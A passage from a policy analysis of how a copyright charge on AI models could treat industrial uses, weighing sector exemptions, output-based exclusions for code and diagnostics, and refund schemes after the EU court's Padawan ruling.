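An exemption for industrial AI would also be hard to define. "Industrial AI" has no legal meaning, and a carmaker uses the same model to check welding reports and to write advertisements. If the exemption applied to the customer, the carmaker would not pay the charge for its advertising, but a small agency would pay it for the same kind of text.

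De la Durantaye argues in a statement on AI and copyright that basic models are building blocks for very different applications and do not themselves replace human works. On that view, lawmakers could instead exempt the models and charge only for applications that compete with authors, such as a service that writes advertising copy. The maintenance assistant would be exempt. But a machine builder can also have a basic model write its manuals directly, without a separate application. Lawmakers would then have to exempt the manuals too or charge the machine builder.

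Excluding certain kinds of output would work better than exempting a sector. If code and machine diagnostics were excluded, factories would avoid much of the cost and technical translators would keep their claim, but programmers would lose theirs. The software industry would save more than factories would. Authors may find that harder to accept than relief for machine makers.

The EU's Court of Justice may force lawmakers to make a distinction of this kind. A factory could cite the court's *Padawan* ruling on copying levies to argue that it shouldn't pay a copyright charge on a model it uses to write control code. Lawmakers could respond by making everyone pay the higher price and letting factories claim some of it back. The packaging company would then have to record which requests were for code and which were for brochures, to recover perhaps €1,000 a year. Few companies of its size would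 bother, and most of the refunds would go to large groups with staff to do the paperwork.
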